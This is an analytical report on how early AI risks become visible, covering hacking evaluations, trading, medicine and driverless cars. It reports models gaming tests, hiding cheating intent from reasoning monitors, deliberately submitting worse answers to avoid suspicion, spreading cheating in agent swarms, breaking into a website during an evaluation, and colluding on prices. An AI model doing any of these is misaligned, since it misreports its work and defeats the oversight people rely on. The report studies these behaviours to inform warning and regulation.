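Moonshot published the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for download in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. So the April announcement came about seven months before anyone could download a model of comparable ability.

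| Sign that outsiders could see | Date | Harm or stand-in for harm | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers' general use of Claude Code | May 2025 | Espionage campaign, Sept 2025 | About 4 months, but the use did not reveal the danger |
| Disclosure of the espionage campaign | Nov 2025 | Comparable model open to download, Nov 2026 | About 12 months, but only for the general danger |
| Tests of Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The same | About 7 months |
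| Glasswing partners' totals | May 2026 | The same | Under 6 months |

Seven months is an upper limit, because an attacker who could trick a closed model into helping, as the spies did, would not have had to wait for an open one.

Seven months was also enough time for some defenders, such as a browser company, but not for others, such as a water company that updates its pumps once a year. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to repair on average, but maintainers could not keep up with the volume, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By 22 May they had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Every user then has to install the repair. In a survey cited by IAPS, only 15% of 150 operators of industrial equipment installed repairs monthly or more often. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours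 by April 2026.

### A known direction and an unknown date

People could arguably have foreseen what Mythos Preview showed by extending existing trends, since every published measure had been going up. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, and Anthropic wrote that its evaluations showed hacking ability doubling in six months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

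The charts showed the direction of change but implied different dates. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or 27 months at AISI's November rate, 19 at the Lyptus rate and 16 at AISI's February estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both AISI trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

Tests can also date advances in ability only within a limited range. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for hacking ability, describes one test of long attacks on which every publicly evaluated model scored 0% at the end of 2025. Within a few months closed models were solving parts of it, but you can't tell from a score of zero whether success is a month or ten years away. At the top of the range, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest exercises every time,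 so AISI could no longer measure how much further its ability went.

Even the people who build the tests misjudged how soon AI would solve the hardest one. After April, AISI made a series of harder ranges, and the hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI expected it to hold "for a lot longer". According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and an error in the set-up gave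 the model a head start.

The warning came from evaluation here too. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its early tests could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale, at which a model can attack many well-defended systems without human help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations after the Zero Energy result to reassess their resilience now. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in mid-November. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one as good would appear between about March and June 2027.

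The value of knowing the date as well as the direction depends on the response. A government that knew only the direction could sensibly pay for safer programming languages or train more security staff, since both take years and will be useful whenever the danger arrives. But nobody would ask thousands of volunteers to stop their other work and repair old code because of a trend on a chart. That took a specific model and a list of specific flaws. This arrangement is weak because it relies on developers choosing to run tests and publish the results. Anthropic did so, but a developer that did neither would have left outsiders with only the trend.

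### Cheating on the tests

Coding work has revealed much more about how AI systems behave. *Reward hacking* means meeting the literal requirements of a task, for example by gaming its tests, without doing what was wanted. It had been a curiosity of AI research for years before it turned up in ordinary programming in 2025.

In February of that year Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model to run Claude Code, that the model sometimes wrote code that simply returned the answers the tests expected, or edited the tests to match its faulty code. In March researchers at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, described a model in training that had found ways to make every test pass without writing the program. A second model could catch this by reading the first one's reasoning. When the researchers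 penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks where it could see the code that scored it. It cheated in less than 1% of runs on a wider set of software tasks, where it mostly could not see that code. The opportunity to cheat evidently matters a great deal, and programming provides plenty of it because the tests are often in the same folder as the code.

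Automatic tests helped programmers adopt AI so early, but an agent that games the tests makes them less reliable by producing mistakes they cannot catch. The sector therefore tolerates less error than it appears to, and somebody still has to read the code. Programmers who read it can find evidence of the gaming, so this behavior is easier to see than hacking ability, which leaves no trace until someone asks the model to use it.

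Developers responded quickly. In May 2025 Anthropic said that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take such shortcuts. The lower rate is good news only if the remaining cases are no harder to detect. According to monkfrom.earth, a personal blog that quotes the system card for Mythos Preview, that model once found a way to cheat and then submitted a worse answer because a near-perfect score would have looked suspicious. Anthropic caught this, but it is a small instance of what Yudkowsky predicted, a system that adjusts what its overseers can see.

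By late 2026, rates of cheating differed widely between models. That December Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covering 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, another Google model, in 62.8%. A company's good experience with one model is therefore weak evidence about the next one it buys, even from the same developer. These rates also come from tests, and a model that recognises a test could cheat more often in real work.

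Agents that work in teams complicate this further. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Seeing the cheating rejected did little to deter them, and the agents continued to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

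Combined with Gray Swan's figures, this is worrying even for the best model. If each of 256 agents independently had a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat is 1 − 0.992²⁵⁶, or about 87%. This number is only illustrative, because the two studies used different scenarios, but it suggests that a tester who examines agents one at a time could find almost nothing wrong with a model that cheats widely when a company runs it in large teams. Ordinary use might then warn people of a problem that an evaluation had missed, if the company checked for cheating and reported it.

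It is less certain how far the habit predicts worse behaviour. An agent that edits a test to finish a job is not trying to escape anyone's control. But METR's report came 13 months before OpenAI agents broke into the website Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored (see "AI developers as the first users of their own models"). By then, programmers had been seeing the same motive for over a year, though with milder consequences, such as an afternoon spent rewriting code.

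## Trading: high returns and strong secrecy

Trading firms have unusually strong reasons both to adopt AI early and to hide what it does for them. A trader who finds a better way to predict prices can profit from it, but usually loses money by telling anyone. Programmers lose little by sharing what they learn about using AI, so they often publish it.

### Why trading firms adopt early

A small improvement in forecasting is worth a lot to a firm that trades large volumes. If a firm trades $10 billion of shares a day and a better model gains it an extra 0.01% on those trades, it earns another $1 million a day, or about $250 million a year.

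The forecasts don't have to be very accurate. In the adoption formula, suppose a trade gains 1 if the forecast is right, loses 1 if it is wrong, and costs 0.02 to make. A model is then worth using if it is right more than 51% of the time (1.02/2), compared with 98% for the hospital task. This holds only while the mistakes are small and unrelated. A fault that repeats in every trade can ruin a firm, as one did at Knight Capital in 2012.

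Traders also have plenty of data and get quick feedback. Exchanges record every price, and traders learn within seconds or days whether a forecast was right, whereas a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked. Firms add news, satellite images and much else. On a conference panel transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the economist Thierry Foucault mentioned a single online marketplace with more than 4,000 data sets. He regards producing information as the basic business of finance, so a technology that makes information cheaper was bound to affect it. But the computers and specialists are expensive, which may give the first firms to invest in them a lasting advantage.

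Finance as a whole ranks near the top of the adoption surveys, though much of that is office work in banks and insurers.

### What a strategy loses when others learn it

Many trading strategies consist of buying underpriced assets. When other traders learn of such a strategy, they buy too, which raises the price and eliminates the bargain.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured this effect for 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict share returns. Portfolios built from these variables returned 26% less between the end of the original study's data and its publication, and 58% less after publication, than they had in the study itself. A portfolio that earned 10% a year in the original study would therefore earn about 7.4% in the first period and 4.2% in the second.

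The first 26% may be partly due to chance, because researchers who try many variables will find some that worked only by luck. McLean and Pontiff treat it as the most that chance could explain, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the strategy from the published research. McLean told Fortune (2012) that these investors' trades push prices closer to the shares' real value. Consistent with this explanation, the fall was larger for variables that had looked more profitable, and returns were higher in shares that are risky or hard to trade, where copying a strategy costs more.

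A journal article isn't the same as a leak to a competitor, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a firm would lose. Faster strategies can stop making money much sooner. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and researcher on the Atlanta Fed panel, described one from prediction markets, where people bet on things like whether an official will say a particular word at a press conference. Gamblers bet too much on words they had heard of, so always betting "no" was profitable. Kedrosky said the profit disappeared about two hours after the Wall Street Journal described the strategy, because so many people had used AI to write programs that copied it.

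A trading firm has the most to lose by revealing its best strategies, so its silence offers almost no reassurance. AI companies keep secrets too, but they need customers to know what their models can do (see "AI developers as the first users of their own models"), while a firm that trades only its own money has no customers.

### What AI does in trading in 2026

Most AI in trading is a kind of machine learning that predates chatbots. These models find patterns in numbers and do one job, such as predicting a price a few seconds ahead. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, reports that machine learning is now widespread in algorithmic trading, citing the AFM's 2023 research. Brokers use it to choose an exchange for each order and to split large orders into pieces that won't move the price. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer both to buy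 and to sell, use it to set their prices and to avoid losing money to better-informed traders.

Language models mostly help with reading and writing. They can extract figures from reports, news and transcripts of investor calls, which a trader or an older model can then use to forecast prices. In a 2024 survey that the AFM cites, 43% of investment managers used AI to bring in unconventional data, a category that includes such figures but also satellite images and weather records.

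An autonomous trading agent would choose and place trades without human approval. The AFM found in April 2026 that such agents were not widespread and that people usually set the limits and approvals. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects supervised assistants to remain the norm in the near term. An Advisor Perspectives opinion piece cites a Bank of England survey in which the potential risks of letting AI trade freely outweighed the potential gains, but adds that individuals can build their own agents and may be bolder. This evidence comes from what firms have told regulators and researchers. A firm with a successful agent would have good reason to keep it secret, so the evidence is better for judging ordinary firms than the most advanced one.

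Even the US government found it hard to learn what firms were using. In June 2024, staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reported on six hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions), including Citadel, Renaissance Technologies and Bridgewater. The six used AI to do research, find patterns and choose what to hold, and some hedge funds had been doing so for decades. But the six called their systems "expert systems", "algorithmic systems" or "optimizers". Several told the investigators that they didn't consider their systems AI, although all the systems met the definition of AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019.

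All six funds said people reviewed the systems and the trades, but none could name a specific point at which a person had to step in. They told their investors little about how, or how often, they tested the systems. The committee's staff recommended common definitions, regular audits and records of every trade involving AI. A survey asking these firms whether they used AI would have produced some unintentionally false answers.

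### What profits show

A trading firm that acquired a much better AI system should make more money. But higher profits can also come from luck, so people might not be able to tell that the AI system was the cause.

Investors commonly judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, S, which is its average annual return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility (the typical size of the swings in its annual return). Call the average excess return μ and the volatility σ, so that S = μ/σ. Over T years, luck typically shifts the measured average by σ/√T. The true average is S√T times as large as that. A common rule of thumb is to believe a result when it is at least twice the typical effect of luck, and setting S√T = 2 gives

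T = (2/S)²

The formula assumes that S stays constant and each day's result is independent of the last. A good but ordinary strategy might have a Sharpe ratio of 1, while the best fast-trading firms can achieve ratios several times higher.

| Sharpe ratio | Time to reach twice the effect of luck | Time to reach three times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 36 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 9 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years 3 months |
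| 4 | 3 months | About 7 months |

Someone watching a whole industry needs the stricter standard in the last column. Among 1,000 firms with no skill, about 23 would by chance pass the test set at twice the effect of luck, but only one or two would pass the test set at three times that effect.

A firm with a Sharpe ratio of 4 can therefore be fairly sure of its success within three months. An outsider usually can't, because the calculation requires the volatility of returns as well as their average. Three months contain about 63 trading days, which give the firm enough daily results to estimate volatility to within roughly 9%. Many outsiders don't see even the annual returns, and one who saw only those would need 63 years of them for the same accuracy.

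Improvements in skill take longer to detect than skill itself. If a new model raised a firm's Sharpe ratio from 1 to 1.5, then by the same reasoning, even someone who knew the old ratio exactly would need (2/0.5)², or 16, years of returns to detect the change. A rise in profit also doesn't show that a firm has become more skilled, because a firm can double its average profit by borrowing money to double its bets.

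Even very high returns can tell the public little about how a trading firm earns them. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which is closed to outside investors, made about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. The returns clearly reflected skill, but other firms spent those three decades trying to work out how Renaissance did it.

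### Two failures in public

The public has learned much more about automated trading from its failures. Two of the best documented are the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital's collapse in 2012.

On 6 May 2010, American share indexes were already down more than 4% for the day amid worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Indexes fell another 5–6% within minutes. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Some shares had meanwhile traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

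The Dow Jones index was down more than 9% at its lowest point, and close to a trillion dollars of market value had temporarily disappeared, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The episode lasted about 36 minutes, and the index closed down 3%.

Nearly five months later, staff of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a detailed reconstruction. They could follow trading second by second, and traced the sale to the mutual fund's program. But in April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. The exchange had records of his orders from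 the day of the crash, but the public didn't hear of them for five years, and people still disagree about how much they contributed to the crash.

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. In late July 2012 it installed new software on the eight servers that sent out its orders, but a technician missed one of them. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an abandoned program, and on the eighth server the setting still switched that program on. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders without tracking which had already been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million and needed other firms to rescue it within days.

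The SEC's order against Knight, published in October 2013, explains the failure in detail, including the reused setting. It also reports that Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and that nobody acted on them. Most of this information came from inside the firm. Trading records alone would have shown many strange orders but not their cause.

Neither failure was a warning of dangerous capability. Both programs followed simple fixed rules and made stupid mistakes very quickly, so the failures belong with the misread medical scan. People noticed them because the prices were absurd or the losses enormous. If a system became much better at predicting or misleading other traders, its owner would make more money, which is much less conspicuous.

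### What regulators can see

A warning from trading would still count if it reached only regulators, and they can get records that the public can't. Exchanges record every order, including those that traders change or cancel, with times accurate to a fraction of a second. In 2012 the SEC voted to combine such records for American shares and options into one database, the consolidated audit trail, and firms began reporting to it in 2020. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to test and monitor their systems, keep records, and be able to reconstruct their trading decisions afterwards. No regulator has comparable records of how programmers or office workers use AI.

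This is a serious objection to calling trading a closed sector, and for some purposes it is right. If regulators had been looking for Sarao's pattern of orders in 2010, they could have found it in the data. Michael Clements of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told Fortune (2025) that AI might cause unusual trading but might also help regulators detect it somewhat better.

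But the records show what a system did, not why it did it or what else it could have done. The AFM says it is no longer simple to explain why a firm placed an order at a particular moment. A model that keeps learning may behave differently even if its code stays the same, and it may use data from several suppliers that the firm cannot fully inspect. The AFM therefore wants firms to record each version of a model, when they retrained it and any change to its objective. It also worries that firms will use language models to write their reports to regulators, and that the models will fill gaps in the data with plausible but false information.

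Even perfect records of orders would cover only the abilities that a firm uses in the market. They would not show, for example, that the firm uses a language model to read company reports.

### Algorithms that learned to collude

Pooled records are most useful for behaviour that involves several firms. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, notes that no single firm's records can show whether agents are colluding or following one another. Collusion normally means that sellers or traders agree to compete less so that they all earn more. Simulations suggest that algorithms can reach the same result without an agreement.

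Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built an artificial market with two well-informed traders. In each round both know the true value of an asset and decide how much of it to buy or sell. Other investors trade at random or respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the orders. The more the two traders buy, the higher they push the price and the less they earn on each unit.

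Suppose the asset's true value is above its usual level by d, and each unit bought raises the price by λ. If the two traders compete, each buys d/(3λ) and earns d²/(9λ). If they acted as a cartel, each would buy d/(4λ) and earn d²/(8λ), which is 25% less trading and 12.5% more profit. But either trader could earn even more in any one round by buying more than its cartel share, which is why economists expect cartels to be fragile.

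The researchers then replaced both traders with Q-learning, a simple and widely used method of learning by trial and error. Each algorithm keeps a table with a score, Q, for every size of trade in every situation. After each round it updates one score:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

The weight on new experience, α, is 0.01, and the weight on the future, ρ, is 0.95. The algorithms trade at random at first, then increasingly choose the option with the highest score. They cannot communicate, and nothing in the code refers to the other trader.

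The two algorithms ended up about three-quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel, with profits about 10% above the competitive level. When there was little random trading, they sustained this through a kind of punishment. Both traded cautiously as long as the last price had moved moderately. After a large move, which usually meant that someone had traded aggressively, both traded aggressively for about two rounds and lost money, then went back to caution. To check that this was the cause, the researchers hid the last price from the algorithms, and the extra profit disappeared.

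When random trading was heavy, the algorithms colluded by accident. Bad luck could give an aggressive trade such a low score that the algorithm never tried it again, whereas a score inflated by good luck came down as the algorithm repeated the trade. Luck affected aggressive trades more, so both algorithms wrongly abandoned them, and because both traded cautiously, both made more money. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". It complicates the obvious remedy of limiting the algorithms' memory, which would hinder the punishment but could make the stupidity worse.

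It is uncertain how far this applies to real markets, and the paper describes itself as a proof of concept. The simulated traders faced one rival, in a market whose rules and conditions never changed. Collusion weakened as the number of traders rose towards nine. The algorithms also needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second, that would take between about three and 8,500 years of New York trading hours. At one round a millisecond, it would take between about one day and eight and a half years, and few markets stay the same for as long as the upper figure.

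Firms can get around the slowness by training in simulated markets, as some hedge funds do. Their algorithms would then have to collude with rivals trained elsewhere, which is harder than colluding with those they trained alongside. However, the result held across many changes to the settings, and collusion grew stronger when the algorithms could see more of the market's history. In a different experiment by Foucault and colleagues, algorithms that set the prices also failed to reach the competitive outcome.

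Language models have colluded in simulations too. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes pricing agents based on GPT-4 that quickly reached prices above the competitive level. In another experiment it describes, sellers colluded much more when they could exchange messages. In one comparison, the model whose written reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices too high, so a supervisor could not rely on that reasoning to detect collusion.

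Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that it means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. That is a fair point about language, and it matters in law because regulators have traditionally looked for messages between the people involved, as Fortune reports. It doesn't affect the finding that other investors would get worse prices.

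Nobody has shown that this is happening in a real market. In a presentation to a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) cited a lack of data as the reason for relying on simulations. Profits would not reveal the collusion either. If a 10% gain raised a firm's Sharpe ratio from 4 to 4.4, even the firm would need (2/0.4)², or 25, years of returns to be confident that anything had changed. A regulator that could see every firm's orders would have a better chance of detecting collusion by looking for bursts of aggressive trading after large price moves. But that test would miss accidental collusion, in which neither algorithm reacts to the other.

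### Which dangerous abilities trading uses

Trading relies on forecasting more than any other skill, and forecasting prices has very little in common with hacking or developing biological weapons. A model that predicts a share price two seconds ahead can do nothing else, so its success is little evidence of what a general-purpose model could do in a laboratory or inside a company's network.

Deception is a closer match. The AFM warns that a self-learning algorithm could discover spoofing on its own. If it placed buy orders before selling and the price rose, it would learn to do so again, without any notion that this misled people. This resembles the reward hacking that programmers have seen. If regulators found learned spoofing in their records, it would be a real warning about how AI systems behave when rewarded only for results. But it would be weak evidence that a system could deceive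 a person in conversation, because the victims are mostly other trading programs and the deception consists of a few numbers.

Manipulating people can also move markets. In April 2025 an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely reported that President Trump was considering a pause in tariffs. The S&P 500 went from 4.7% down to 3.4% up within minutes, then fell back when the White House denied the report. An AI system that was good at inventing believable rumours could be very profitable. But law-abiding firms have no use for one, so the first users would probably be criminals, and the sector would fail the condition of precedence.

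Trading does use the ability to earn money, which matters for loss of control because a system acting outside human control might need money to rent computers. A trading agent that reliably made a profit by itself would have shown this ability. At present it would still need an account with a broker, and brokers and exchanges control who gets access. Trading gives a system no practice in copying itself to other computers or resisting being shut down.

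The overlap is complete for one danger, the danger to markets themselves. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can withstand foolish traders as long as their mistakes are independent, and that agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes. Alejandro Lopez Lira of the University of Florida found that language models produced surprisingly effective trading strategies but also "very strange, correlated trading behaviour", according to *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading*. In Kedrosky's simulations, a market began to go from one crisis to another once adaptive AI made up about 6% of it. Foucault is less sure that AI will make traders more alike, because firms that use the same algorithm can feed it different data. Small crashes could give regulators useful warning of larger ones, as the flash crash did. The SEC approved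 automatic pauses for individual shares within weeks of the flash crash.

A trading firm might also be among the first to use a far more capable general system, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of a very expensive AI. The firm would want to keep the purchase secret, and it would have no reason to test whether the system could also hack a power company.

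## Medicine and driverless cars: slow adoption and public records

Hospitals and taxi companies can't use AI as freely as software companies can, because its mistakes may injure people. The rules that slow adoption in these sectors also require them to report much of what goes wrong. A trading firm can keep a new model secret for years, but a driverless taxi company has to tell the American government when one of its cars hits a pedestrian.

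### Why dangerous work adopts AI late

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. A new AI method has no economic effect until somebody builds a product with it and people change how they work. Both steps take time, and they take longest where errors can cause serious harm.

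Part of the evidence for slow adoption is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems use decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is harder to foresee how a complicated model will behave in every situation. The list is better evidence of slow adoption than of its cause, since simple models may also remain in use because they are cheap and easy to defend in court.

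Driverless cars are a clearer case. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself and improving after each round. Driverless cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions, which gives developers better data. But that loop has taken more than two decades because developers could not safely make each round much bigger than the last.

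*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, agrees that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work. It objects mainly to the use of this slow spread to play down AI's overall impact. Health care's rate of AI use is slightly above the national average in the Census survey, but most of that use is probably clerical.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to require an AI system to perform reliably in less critical work before they trust it with important decisions. They imagine a robot whose owner asks it to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something dangerous. If this is right, low-stakes sectors would give early warning of bad behaviour, and the behaviour would do little harm there.

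### The sepsis model

A system can pass its early tests and still fail, as one medical model did. Epic, whose software holds patients' records at many American hospitals, built the model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in JAMA Internal Medicine. It covered 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them involved sepsis, so about seven in eight were false alarms. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76–83%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

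Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to the model's use of whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis as an input. This is an excellent clue in old records but useless on a ward, because a doctor who has started treatment doesn't need the warning.

They cite the model as an example of why cautious organisations adopt AI slowly. But hundreds of hospitals had adopted it for a life-and-death task before outsiders published a large test of it, which does not fit their account of gradual trust. The patients in the Michigan study left hospital in 2018 and 2019, so the hospital had the evidence well over a year before the public did.

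The case is less damaging to a more careful version of the claim. Epic's tests used old records, but a hospital could have run the model on current patients for a few months without showing anyone the alerts. That would have been a real trial with low stakes, and it would probably have exposed the problem, because the model would have had the same kinds of patients and the same missing information as it did later.

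### When a good record carries over

Even a fair trial may be too short to rule out rare serious failures. Suppose a system completes n independent tasks without a serious failure, and its true failure rate is p. The chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tasks, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. That might be fine for drafting advertisements, but a hospital that used the system for 100,000 decisions a year could have 300 serious failures.

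The calculation also depends on the new tasks resembling the old ones. Nolla Health, a start-up whose AI system prescribes acne creams in Utah, is also exploring birth control, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Prescribing acne cream mostly requires judging a patient's skin, whereas prescribing the combined contraceptive pill requires finding out whether the patient smokes or has the kind of migraine that raises the risk of a stroke. Thousands of good decisions about acne would be weak evidence that the system asks the right questions about stroke risk.

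A system might also behave well only when little is at stake. If it could tell unimportant tasks from important ones, its good record on unimportant tasks would not show how it would behave on important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add protections outside the model in case detection fails.

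Results from software development give some support to both sides. A second model could catch an OpenAI model cheating by reading its reasoning, but only until researchers penalised the thoughts that revealed the cheating. A model's record can also mislead without any deception. OpenAI's o3 cheated far more often where it could see the code that scored it. A good record on minor tasks may therefore not carry over to important work, where there is often more to gain by cheating and more access that makes it possible.

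Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about faults that appear often and in any setting, such as a robot that takes every order literally. Their argument is much weaker for faults that are rare or that appear only when the system has unusual access, and those faults matter more for loss of control.

### What driverless-car companies must report

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Under an amended order that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report the most serious crashes, including those that kill someone or set off an airbag, and can report minor ones monthly. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold some details as confidential.

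The reports include very small collisions. In an earlier release of data from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, 45% of the crashes reported under the order changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. The reports can also show that a human was involved. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla filing classified as a collision by a remote operator.

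Waymo uses its crash data to compare its cars with human drivers. Its latest figures run to June 2026 and cover 271 million driverless miles in five areas. Waymo counts every crash, regardless of fault, and estimates how many crashes an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same places. The last two columns below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars |
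|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | about 58 | about 3 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 82% | about 435 | about 78 |

Three is so few that chance could easily have made it one or eight. Even if the human benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction in serious-injury crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still a large improvement. The company produced the comparison itself, but outsiders can check its crashes against the federal reports, and Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review.

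Quartz also reports analysts' concerns that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and that the worst crashes are too rare to learn much about them from the data. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher than one per 100 million, and Waymo has not yet driven that far. Strictly, the count should restart whenever the company changes the software enough to alter how the cars drive.

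The cars are also spreading faster than before. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet drove nearly a fifth of its total mileage in the next three months. Slow adoption of a safety-critical technology may end quite suddenly once the technology is good enough, as the adoption formula suggests.

Crash comparisons can miss some failures. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A car that stops in front of an ambulance may delay it by several minutes without hitting anything, and crash data would not include the delay. A fleet can therefore have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still endanger people in a way that human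 drivers rarely do.

This is a good example of public warning. The failure happened in the street, in front of firefighters and police officers who had reason to complain, while driverless taxis still served only a few cities. The following week, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was working on new requirements for how the cars behave. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists another planned rule, on testing the cars and finding measures that would predict their safety as well as track it. NHTSA would begin by asking for public comment, so a final rule could be years away.

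### How medicine approves AI and records harm

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. A company usually needs the FDA's permission before selling a device that could do significant harm. It has to show that a new high-risk device is safe and effective, but many other devices only have to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often takes much less evidence to show. By January 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis model as part of their records software without FDA review.

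Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury after learning that the device may have caused it. Hospitals have to report such cases too, and the FDA puts the reports in a public database. This system works best when a device visibly breaks. If an AI system overlooks a tumour, the patient may not find out for a year, and the doctor may reasonably blame the disease, so nobody will report the error unless somebody suspects the software.

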